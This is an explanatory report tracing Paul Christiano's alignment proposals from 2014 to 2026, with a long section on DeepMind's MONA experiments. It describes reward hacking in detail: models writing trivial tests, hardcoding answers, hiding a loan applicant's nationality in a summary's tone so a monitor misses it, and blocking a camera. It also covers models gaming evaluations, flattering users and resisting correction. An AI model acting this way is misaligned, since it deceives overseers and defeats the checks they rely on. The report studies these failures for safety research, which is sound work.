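# Paul Christiano's alignment proposals, 2014 to 2026: which were carried on and which lapsed

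## The problem, the researcher and the timeline

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what the people operating them want. Since 2014 he has proposed several methods for this, mainly approval-directed agents, iterated amplification, eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and in April 2024 took a post in the US government. By August 2026 he was back at ARC as executive director, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Other researchers have developed some of his proposals much further, but have not continued others since he stopped working on them.

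### What "aligned" means

Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on catastrophic risk from AI, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Christiano uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean what he calls intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described this as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do."

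Christiano compares an AI to a human assistant. Suppose the assistant believes his employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, when she prefers oranges. On Christiano's definition the assistant is aligned, because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Telling him about the oranges would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. A misaligned assistant would know she prefers oranges and buy apples anyway, because the shop pays him a commission.

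The definition separates motive from competence, and Christiano thinks motive is the more urgent problem. A well-meaning system that lacks information makes ordinary mistakes and will usually help people fix them, but a very capable system with some other aim has a reason to interfere with corrections. The definition leaves out some problems, such as an aligned system accidentally building a misaligned successor, or giving people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up. Critics complained that this definition took the name "alignment" away from such problems and made them look optional. Christiano granted that it wasn't obvious that intent alignment should come first, but said he mainly wanted to be able to discuss it separately.

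He also granted that the definition is imprecise. Nobody knows exactly what "trying" means for a neural network, and it can't be inferred from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, yet many people have no interest in reproducing.

### Training by reward

Much of the worry comes from reinforcement learning, one way of training AI systems. Developers set a task and a rule that gives each attempt a numerical score, the reward. The model makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. No one writes a goal into the model at any point.

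In chess the reward is easy to define because somebody wins. Nobody can write such a rule for "give a helpful answer," and the usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. TIME magazine counts Christiano among the method's principal architects. METR, which tests AI models and began as a project of ARC, credits him in its profile *Paul Christiano* with leading the research for the paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. The person whose judgement supplies the reward is the overseer, a term that appears in nearly all of his proposals.

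The difficulty is that the reward measures the overseer's opinion of the work. Write the score of an answer *x* as

*s(x) = q(x) + e(x)*

where *q* is how good the answer really is and *e* is the overseer's error in judging it. Training pushes up *s*, and it has no access to *q* on its own. Where the overseer judges well, *e* stays near zero and a better score means a better answer. Where she can't check the work, the model can gain just as much by raising *e*, and that may be the easier route. One of Christiano's examples is city planning. Developers could train a model to produce plans that sound good to human judges, but to find out whether a superhuman plan is any good they would have to build the city, at a cost of billions.

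This doesn't show that such a model *wants* reward in any sense. A model can earn a lot of reward in training without aiming at it, much as people can be good at having children without aiming at that. Christiano accepts this point. It matters because a model that aims at reward and one that doesn't may be indistinguishable during training, then behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. A model that aims at reward is called a reward-seeker. Training-gaming is a slightly wider term, for a model that pursues whatever behaviour training is most likely to reinforce.

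In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he doesn't trust penalties to stop models from cheating. A penalty can teach a model either to stop cheating or to avoid the penalty, and he thinks evidence from the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely. A powerful enough system could avoid a penalty by stopping people from noticing the cheating, or from regaining control after they notice. He sees little conceptual difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward and a smarter model that would try to take over the US government.

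He is more worried that a model might drift during training into an ambitious long-term goal of its own. Models can already tell when they are being evaluated, so such a model could behave perfectly in every test to be deployed as widely as possible. Training would then reinforce it.

These are all arguments about future systems, and Christiano hedges them. He says it isn't clear that scaling up current training would produce robust reward-seekers. He guesses there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He has no model behind this estimate, and it leaves a substantial chance that today's methods will work.

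### Two requirements for a solution

Christiano has held his proposals to two standards for most of his career. The first is that a method should work for the kind of machine learning that people actually use. In November 2016 he argued that researchers should concentrate on what he called prosaic AI, a system that reproduces human abilities using familiar learning algorithms and much more computing power, without any fundamentally new discovery about how intelligence works. He pointed out that one could already sketch the code for such a system, but nobody knew what code to write for the alignment schemes of the time.

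He put the chance of prosaic AI above 10% and thought that was enough to justify working on it, though he didn't claim it was likely. He argued partly that waiting for more detail would gain researchers little. If the most likely design has probability *p*, a researcher who bets on it now loses at most a factor of 1/*p* in efficiency compared with one who knows the design in advance. If that probability is one in four, knowing the design would make research at most four times as efficient. He also argued that if prosaic AI came at all, it might come soon, while little alignment work existed. He guessed that an hour of research was worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

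Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought nobody could align a system built this way. Christiano answered that to be sure of this they would have to rule out every possible method, which would be difficult. If they were right, he wanted to know early, because the world would then have to rely on agreements to hold such systems back.

Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC*, he called the essay a good description of 2026. He is judging his own forecast, but it is a fair sketch of the leading models now. He had imagined a large neural network, coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and trained by some variant of reinforcement learning. His one regret is that he put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding of existing systems, which he now believes should make up the large majority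 of alignment work.

The second requirement concerns the alignment tax, which is the extra resources and lost performance involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, counts developer time and computing power as well as money. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. At the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and none. Christiano distinguishes between getting companies and governments to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it, and his own proposals belong to the second approach.

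Christiano would count an alignment method as a success if *T(C)/C* falls towards zero as systems become more powerful, where *C* is the cost of building a system without regard to alignment and *T(C)* is the extra cost of aligning it. A method that always adds a fifth to the cost fails this strict test, while one that adds a large fixed sum passes.

The reason for such strictness is competition. If alignment puts developers at a disadvantage, the most capable systems will tend to come from whoever accepts the most risk. Governments could require everyone to align their systems, but they would have to enforce the rule at home and agree on it abroad, and both get harder as the disadvantage grows. Christiano also argued, more practically, that it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is competitive but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive one will be, so a looser standard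 invites wishful thinking.

He also wanted methods that keep working however powerful the underlying learning becomes, and that hold up in the worst case. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center still work this way. They are dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as they can see a plausible way it would eventually break down, which lets them reject most ideas on paper. They acknowledge that they may miss methods that succeed because of some helpful structure in real models. A sceptic could add that ordinary systems may turn out robust enough in practice even if nobody can prove it, in which case years of work will have gone into meeting an unnecessary standard. Because proposals are so easily rejected under this rule, Christiano's decision to drop one is weak evidence that it would have failed.

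### Positions and proposals

Christiano published his essay on approval-directed agents in December 2014, while he was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished his PhD in 2017 and went to OpenAI. Christiano (2018) arranged his posts into a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, and included approval-directed agents as part of the "basic intuition" for that newer scheme.

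Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021, according to *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (Christiano, 2021), which he posted on 26 April, when ARC had a staff of one. On 16 April 2024, NIST, the standards agency that housed the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced his appointment to the institute in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025, according to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

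The last two moves overlap with the government job. When he announced his return to ARC in August 2026, he was still spending one day a week at CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), dated 9 September, reports that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation, the better source on its own board, says he has a seat on that board and is a non-voting observer on the company's.

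| Date | Position | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Approval-directed agents: the agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection |
| 2015 to 2018 | Doctoral student; from 2017 at OpenAI | Iterated amplification: a person with many copies of a model as assistants helps to train the next model |
| 2021 to 2022 | Left OpenAI in January 2021; founder of ARC from April | Eliciting latent knowledge: training a model to report what it knows, even where a human would believe something else |
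| 2022 to 2024 | ARC | Heuristic arguments: formal but fallible arguments about what a neural network will do |
| April 2024 | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute (CAISI from June 2025) | No new proposal; ARC continues with heuristic arguments |
| August 2026 | Executive director, ARC | Mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour, used to predict how it will act in new situations |
| September 2026 | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | None attached to the role |

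The table understates the activity during the government years. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published throughout, and one of the posts it lists covers work Christiano did jointly with others.

### Carried on, absorbed or lapsed

This report classes each proposal as carried on, absorbed or lapsed. A proposal was carried on if people other than Christiano published work that uses its central mechanism, the step without which it would be a different proposal. It was absorbed if that mechanism survives under another name, usually as part of a larger method. It lapsed if a search of the published literature finds neither.

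The test is based on mechanisms because citations can mislead. Researchers can cite the amplification essays and then train a model on ordinary human ratings, which does not continue the proposal. Others may rebuild the whole scheme without having heard of Christiano. "Absorbed" is the hardest label to apply because two groups can arrive at the same mechanism independently. The label records that an idea is in use, and deciding who deserves credit requires separate evidence. Work by ARC's own staff counts as carrying a proposal on, but an outside group spending its own money on an idea is stronger evidence that the idea no longer depends on its author.

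A proposal may lapse because researchers found a flaw or because the one person pursuing it moved on to another idea, so "lapsed" is not a judgment of its merit. It is also the label most likely to be wrong because of unpublished work. AI developers publish only part of how they train their models, and Christiano spent about four years at one of them. A proposal that proved useful in commercial training could be in daily use without a published paper, so the label is least reliable for the proposals closest to ordinary training practice.

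## Approval-directed agents and later training on approval

The oldest of these proposals is the closest to how companies now train their models. In 2014 Christiano suggested building an agent that pursues no goal of its own and takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. Most people who wrote about AI safety at the time assumed that a powerful AI would pursue a goal, and asked how to make that goal a good one.

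### The 2014 proposal

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano explains the idea through a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. (Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, hosted a copy of the essay.) For each decision, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

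Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh doesn't have to rate any himself. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and Arthur can predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought, even about decisions that would never be worth hours of real time. Christiano preferred a few hours of imagined thought to a very long period of reflection, which might change Hugh's priorities in strange ways. For instance, Hugh might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation.

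Suppose Hugh owns an online shop and Arthur looks after its customers. Arthur has three options, with invented numbers:

| Action | Expected average review score (out of 100) | Expected rating from Hugh (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Refund unhappy customers the same day | 75 | 0.82 |
| Delete the bad reviews | 95 | 0.05 |
| Adopt an unfamiliar pricing scheme | 88 | 0.40 |

The 0.82 reflects Arthur's uncertainty about how Hugh would rate the refunds. He thinks there is an 80% chance that Hugh would rate them at 0.9 and a 20% chance that Hugh would worry about the cost and say 0.5, so the expected rating is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Arthur issues refunds, whereas an agent that maximises the review score deletes the bad reviews.

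The third row shows a drawback of this approach. Suppose the pricing scheme is excellent, but Hugh couldn't see why even after an afternoon of thinking about it. Arthur will pass it up, because he acts only on what looks good to both of them. Christiano acknowledges this, noting that an approval-directed chess player would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good.

Hugh also has to rate actions carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh can avoid this by making his ratings reflect the stakes. If waiting always earned 0.995, while driving earned 1 on a sound bridge and 0 on a collapsing one, Arthur would wait.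 Hugh can also mark down any crossing Arthur makes without knowing the bridge is safe.

### Why it might be safer

Christiano's main claim was that mistakes in setting up an approval-directed agent would do less harm than mistakes in giving an agent a goal. If the overseer is apathetic and would rate actions only superficially, the agent does lazy work, and the overseer notices and fixes the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it.

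The same reasoning applies to resisting correction. An agent that maximises the review score will tend to object when Hugh wants to change its goal, since the new goal would lead to lower review scores. Arthur has no such reason to object, because if Hugh would approve of Arthur being shut down or rewritten, cooperating is the top-rated action. Christiano thought an approval-directed agent would even look for flaws in its own design if its overseer wanted it to. He also thought it could behave well here without a subtle grasp of human values, since even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that people disapprove of actions that take control away from them.

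Judging actions is also more practical, because an overseer can start with the small decisions of a simple agent and improve as the agent does. An overseer who judges outcomes would, at the limit, have to evaluate the entire future of the universe.

Christiano gave arguments for all this but no experiments. In a comment on a related essay on Arbital, he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to his optimism about robustness.

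### The limits of the overseer, and bootstrapping

If Arthur can never do better than Hugh can judge, it isn't obvious why anyone would want him once AI systems become more capable than people. Christiano answered that Hugh's imagined deliberation can be much longer than any real one, and can include powerful computers or assistants. Hugh can also judge smaller decisions, for example by rating how a chess program explores possible moves instead of the move it finally plays. If Arthur makes billions of tiny decisions and each one gets hours of imagined thought, the whole system can end up much smarter than Hugh.

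His more ambitious answer was to let Arthur help. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano starts from the observation that a weak agent who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. The slightly smarter agent can then oversee the next. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Arthur proposes an action. With some probability, the system pauses and asks the real Hugh to rate it.
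2. Before answering, Hugh may consult another copy of Arthur.
3. Hugh oversees that copy too, and may use yet another copy to do so.
4. A model learns to predict Hugh's ratings from the answers collected, and Arthur uses the predictions to choose actions.

Early on, Arthur has little training data and isn't much help. As he improves, he and Hugh together become a better judge, so Arthur learns from better ratings. In principle, this continues until Arthur is limited by technology rather than by the overseer.

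This approach depends on the team remaining more capable than the agent it judges at every stage, and on small errors not accumulating across stages. Christiano does not prove either condition. Strengthening the overseer became his main concern, and he moved on to iterated amplification, which he built around that step.

### Manipulating the rating

The other serious objection is that Arthur might learn to produce actions that merely look good. A clever agent can search through many possible actions, and Hugh may badly misjudge some of them.

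Christiano had two replies in 2014. The first was that Arthur chooses the action with the highest predicted rating now and doesn't try to influence what Hugh will say later, so he has no reason to spend ten steps setting up a situation in which Hugh's ratings become worthless. This helps against long schemes but not against a single misleading action. To address that, Christiano's second reply proposed that Arthur's internal decisions should also follow approval. If Arthur decides what to think about according to what Hugh would endorse, he won't look for holes in Hugh's judgement, because Hugh wouldn't endorse that.

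That reply depends on being able to build such an agent. Christiano asked whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it, and thought this was probably the most important question to follow up. He also worried about methods that search blindly for agents whose behaviour scores well, because an agent that earned approval in every test might not seek approval in general.

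This matters because modern training resembles that kind of search. Christiano at first concluded that blind search probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, but he later withdrew that conclusion and made this setting his main priority. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later version of the proposal, takes a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm as given and addresses how to use it safely.

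By the amplification years, the answer to manipulation had become auditing. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes an agent that optimises for something like the rating from 1 to 5 that people would give if they saw it act. To stop the agent from just looking good, the overseer also trains it to explain its actions in any amount of detail, checks a random sample of the explanations very thoroughly, and punishes deception severely. Zhu admits there is no guarantee that the explanations would match what the agent was computing. He thinks honesty would probably be the easiest way to earn reward, much as a company that lies to its auditor has trouble keeping its accounts consistent. But companies do falsify their accounts when auditors are careless, and Zhu calls producing comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary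 reasoning a major open problem.

### Learning from human preferences

The best-known descendant, if it is one, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the 2017 paper that Christiano led, people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour instead of written answers. The reward model, the network that learns to predict their choices, assigns a predicted reward to each moment of a clip. If the predicted rewards add up to *R₁* in one clip and *R₂* in the other, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

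*P* = exp(*R₁*) / (exp(*R₁*) + exp(*R₂*))

If *R₁* is 2 and *R₂* is 1, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choices more probable, and the person keeps comparing new clips as the agent changes.

Like Arthur, this agent acts on a learned prediction of what a human would think. But the human in the 2017 method gives a quick verdict on behaviour that has already happened, without hours of reflection, real or imagined. More importantly, the agent maximises the sum of predicted rewards over a long stretch of behaviour, so it can accept a poor rating now in exchange for better ones later, which Arthur never does. In this sense the 2017 agent has a goal, which is to score well under a learned model of human taste.

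When developers train a chatbot on ratings of single answers, each answer is the whole task, and there is nothing later to plan for. The result is close to an approval-directed agent with a hasty overseer. As one would expect, chatbots trained this way learn to tell users what they want to hear. Most of the mechanism in Christiano's 2014 essay is therefore in everyday commercial use, but without the long reflection that was supposed to make it trustworthy.

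### Rating the steps of an argument

Another line of work concerned whether to reward a model for a correct final answer or for each step of the reasoning that leads to it. In 2022 Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued for supervising the process. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches. It found that rewarding outcomes produces correct final answers with little human labelling, but that feedback on the steps, or something that approximates it, helps to get sound reasoning as well. The paper recommends rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and rewarding the process in most other cases.

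A step of reasoning is an action, so a person who rates steps is doing something like Hugh's job. But the model can still plan around the ratings if the algorithm also passes the reward for the final answer back to earlier steps. It then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, whether or not the score is deserved. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method that does not pass the final reward back.

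### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines myopic optimisation, in which the training algorithm takes only the current step into account, with non-myopic approval, in which the overseer who rates that step thinks about the future. Daniel Filan, who interviewed one of the researchers on AXRP in June 2025, describes the method as optimising actions against "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good."

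The target is multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Multi-step hacking takes at least two steps that work together to earn the score. People find it hard to catch because each step can look harmless and early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step *i* with the reward for that step plus everything that follows:

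*rᵢ* + *γrᵢ₊₁* + *γ²rᵢ₊₂* + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits the same action with

*rᴵᵢ* + *rᴬᵢ*

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may think as hard as she likes, hear the agent's explanation or commission a research project. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

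Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule the agent has no incentive at step *i* to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the rater about the action she is judging. MONA therefore addresses long schemes like Arthur's but not a single misleading action, a problem that Christiano's first reply in 2014 also left unsolved.

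Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's 2014 essay and write that it sets out a conceptual target similar to their approval signal, which they formalise and test. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the term "non-myopic approval" draws on his approval-directed agents. Christiano wasn't the first to think of training on immediate human judgement. Farquhar and colleagues cite work from 2012 that did so, though not to prevent reward hacking. Approval direction still counts as carried on, because an outside group at a large company published experiments on its central mechanism.

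#### Writing tests for one's own code

In the first of three environments, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solves programming problems in two steps. It writes ten tests, then writes code and gets a reward for passing its own tests. Another model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but nobody checks whether they cover the problem properly.

For example, suppose a model gets a reward of 0.1 for tests that are marked as good, and up to 1 for its code, in proportion to the share of tests it passes. If the model writes thorough tests and its code passes 70% of them, the total is 0.8. If it writes trivial tests, it still gets the 0.1, because the tests are correct, and its code passes all of them, for a total of 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, which pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both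 cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. A small penalty for long code probably encouraged this. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, and the difference appeared across ten training runs of each method.

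#### Hiding a loan applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the same model reviews synthetic loan applications. It writes a summary, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on that summary, and a monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A right decision scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

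The ordinary agent beat that ceiling and almost never triggered the monitor, because it hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, which meant "accept" in this data, the agent praised her very low debt-to-income ratio. When she was English, it warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality label greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score, which confirms that it was using nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the label did not affect its score.

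Farquhar and colleagues also report that in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. If so, the monitor didn't teach it to hide anything, and removing a monitor won't necessarily prevent hidden reasoning.

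#### Blocking a camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole. The agent can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

Because the world is so simple, the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the algorithm optimises. With one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, but it blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. They also added noise to the approval signal to imitate a less perceptive overseer. Noisier approval made the agent worse at the task, but at some horizon it still performed well without hacking. In another test they began with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

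The researchers designed all these small environments so that ordinary training would go wrong. In the programming task, they told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good for training to improve it. They also built an auction environment, expecting ordinary training to teach two agents to collude over prices. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. The results show that the incentive argument works where the hack is easy to find, but not how often such hacks arise in realistic training.

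#### When approval depends on results

The ban on using real consequences matters a great deal. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen copy of the model reached when it finished the task from each summary. This form of approval sounds better informed, but hacking came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the answer that nationality predicted.

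The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. A slightly riskier one judges how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice. If the overseer watches the whole task and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Even relying on a prediction market is risky, because traders might spot the hidden nationality in a summary and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it was there.

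#### The cost

Training with MONA gives up strategies that no human would have recognised as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played a move against Lee Sedol in 2016 that baffled top players but proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move. The loss is of the same kind as in the example of the unfamiliar pricing scheme, and here the agent's designers accept it on purpose.

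The loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if approval is ideal, though nobody has a perfect overseer. They also prove that if approval comes from an expert's own estimates, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so it can surpass the human it learns from. MONA doesn't guarantee safety. An agent might stumble into a long hack whose every step looks good to people, or might have picked up a goal of its own that training never rewarded. The second possibility is Christiano's 2014 worry about internal goal-directed behaviour, which MONA doesn't settle. MONA also does nothing to prevent one-step cheating. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test.

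They meant MONA for systems whose cheating people can no longer detect. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they thought developers could monitor and patch. This makes adoption awkward, because a developer would have to accept a visible drop in performance, the alignment tax, at a time when nobody can see the problem it prevents, by assumption. A commenter on their post asked whether a general computer-using agent would just learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Someone suggested in reply that it would more likely be a bit inefficient, since an overseer who approved the wrong link on a restaurant's website would approve going back on the next step.

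#### A follow-up in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 and released the code for Camera Dropbox. In the original experiments, approval came from a near-ideal source, a formula with the intended behaviour built in, whereas a real system would have to learn its overseer's judgements from limited data. Heath (2026) used the code to examine this gap in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

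Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the data that DeepMind had released. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended thing 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. This check confirmed DeepMind's reported results but wasn't an independent replication, because the data came from the original training runs. He then trained new agents on approval that simple classifiers had learned from examples. The best of them never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time.

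Heath is rightly cautious about this result. His agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. With more training, it might learn to do the task properly or to block the camera.

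## Iterated amplification, 2015 to 2018

In the four years after his 2014 essay, Christiano turned the idea of letting an agent help its overseer into a general training method. He first called its central step bootstrapping, then renamed it capability amplification in 2016 because people used "bootstrapping" for too many other things. The full scheme became known as iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

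Christiano designed iterated amplification to keep the relative safety of imitation without stopping at human ability. A model that imitates a person will behave roughly as that person would, but it won't become much more capable than the person. Training on reward doesn't have this limit, but it reinforces the overseer's mistakes. In iterated amplification, each new model imitates a person working with many copies of the previous model, rather than a person working alone.

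### The algorithm

Amplification makes a stronger system out of a weaker one. In one of Christiano's examples, a question-answering model can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, but a person and the model together can, because the person asks it simpler questions. She asks how to measure solubility, and the model's answer is to see how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. She asks how much salt dissolves in a litre and gets 360 grams. She asks the same about sugar, gets 2 kilograms, and concludes that sugar is between five and six times as soluble.

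The drawback is that every answer now takes a person's time and several calls to the model. Distillation removes this cost by training a new model to give, in one pass, the answer that the person and her assistants would have reached. The new model then becomes the assistant. With *H* for the person, the procedure is:

1. Train a first model, *A₀*, to imitate *H* on questions she can answer alone.
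2. Let *H* answer harder questions with many copies of *A₀*. She splits each question, gives the pieces to the copies and combines their answers.
3. Train a new model, *A₁*, to predict the answers from step 2 directly.
4. Go back to step 2 with *A₁* in place of *A₀*, and keep going.

Suppose *H* always asks ten sub-questions. *A₀* stands in for one person, so *H* with ten copies of it amounts to 11 people. Each copy of *A₁* then stands in for 11 people, and *H* with ten copies of *A₁* amounts to 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 people.

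| Model | What it learns to imitate | People in the equivalent tree |
|---|---|---|
| *A₀* | One person | 1 |
| *A₁* | A person with ten copies of *A₀* | 11 |
| *A₂* | A person with ten copies of *A₁* | 111 |
| *A₃* | A person with ten copies of *A₂* | 1,111 |

The last row describes an organisation with one person at the top and three levels below her, of 10, 100 and 1,000 people. If each of them worked for an hour, one answer would take 1,111 hours of labour, while *A₃* answers in one pass. The method doesn't require 1,111 people, because *H* only does the job at the top and the copies do the rest. With *b* sub-questions per person and *d* levels below the top, the tree holds 1 + *b* + *b²* + … + *bᵈ* people, so with *b* = 10, three more rounds would take it past a million.

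These numbers describe what the model is trained to copy, and the copy may be poor. No network can fit 1,111 hours of thought into one pass for every possible question. Christiano expected a distilled model to manage a task only if the group could do it and the learning algorithm could learn it. He treated the scheme as an outline with interchangeable parts, and thought the intuitions behind it might matter more than the scheme.

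### HCH, the limit of the process

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of the tree. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This ideal is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH," a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested.

The definition is circular, and it only works if the questions get smaller. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, he gets an infinite chain of Hughs and no answer. If he answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, every branch eventually ends. When the questions don't get smaller, several different sets of answers can satisfy the definition. One reader of the essay imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. He was told that somebody would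 have to rule out such solutions, since the training method couldn't be relied on to avoid them.

Nobody can build HCH, but it gives the training a target that people can study in theory. Christiano called it his best way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment." If even an unlimited tree of Hughs couldn't do some task, more rounds of this kind of amplification wouldn't help.

No one knows how much such a tree could do. One reader asked about a version with ten levels, where each person has one day and can ask ten sub-questions. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and do three million years of work. According to the reply, it might start without calculus and get as far as general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to larger pieces of work, though most people were less optimistic.

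Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In weak HCH, people can only take questions from above and send questions down. In strong HCH, they can also message one another and use a shared memory, so the tree can in principle carry out any computation. By 2018, Christiano meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH." The shared memory is supposed to help with knowledge that takes years to build up. Someone who doesn't know calculus can't learn to design a rocket in a day, but the memory could hold the knowledge while individuals add small pieces to it. Zhu wrote that he was still somewhat confused about how this would work.

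Zhu also corrects the common misreading that distilled models are small HCHs. Copies split up the work only during amplification, and the distilled model is an ordinary network that may reach the same answers by a quite different route. So even if a person would approve of every step in the tree, she can't conclude that she would approve of what happens inside the model.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

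A similar loop had already worked in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called it a proof of concept for his scheme.

The program learns two functions of the board. The function *p* predicts which move the program will end up choosing, and *v* predicts who will win. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, using *p* to pick the lines worth exploring and *v* to judge the positions they lead to. The search finds better moves than *p* would alone, and training then adjusts *p* to pick those moves without searching. A better *p* makes the search stronger, which gives *p* a better target. The search is the amplification and the training of *p* is the distillation.

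Unlike most tasks people want AI to do, a game of Go always has a winner. Even if both sides play at random, *v* has a real result to learn from. One commenter on the essay pointed out that iterated amplification has no equivalent. The reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and therefore more likely to be stable.

The search also optimizes for a fixed goal, and Christiano didn't think a search for some simple goal in the real world would keep a system aligned. He hoped that letting a system think for longer might keep it aligned. If a model already wants to be aligned, in some sense, more thought could make it both smarter and better aligned. So he needed an amplification method that makes a model more capable without changing what it is trying to do, which he then considered a tractable research problem.

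### The 2018 experiments

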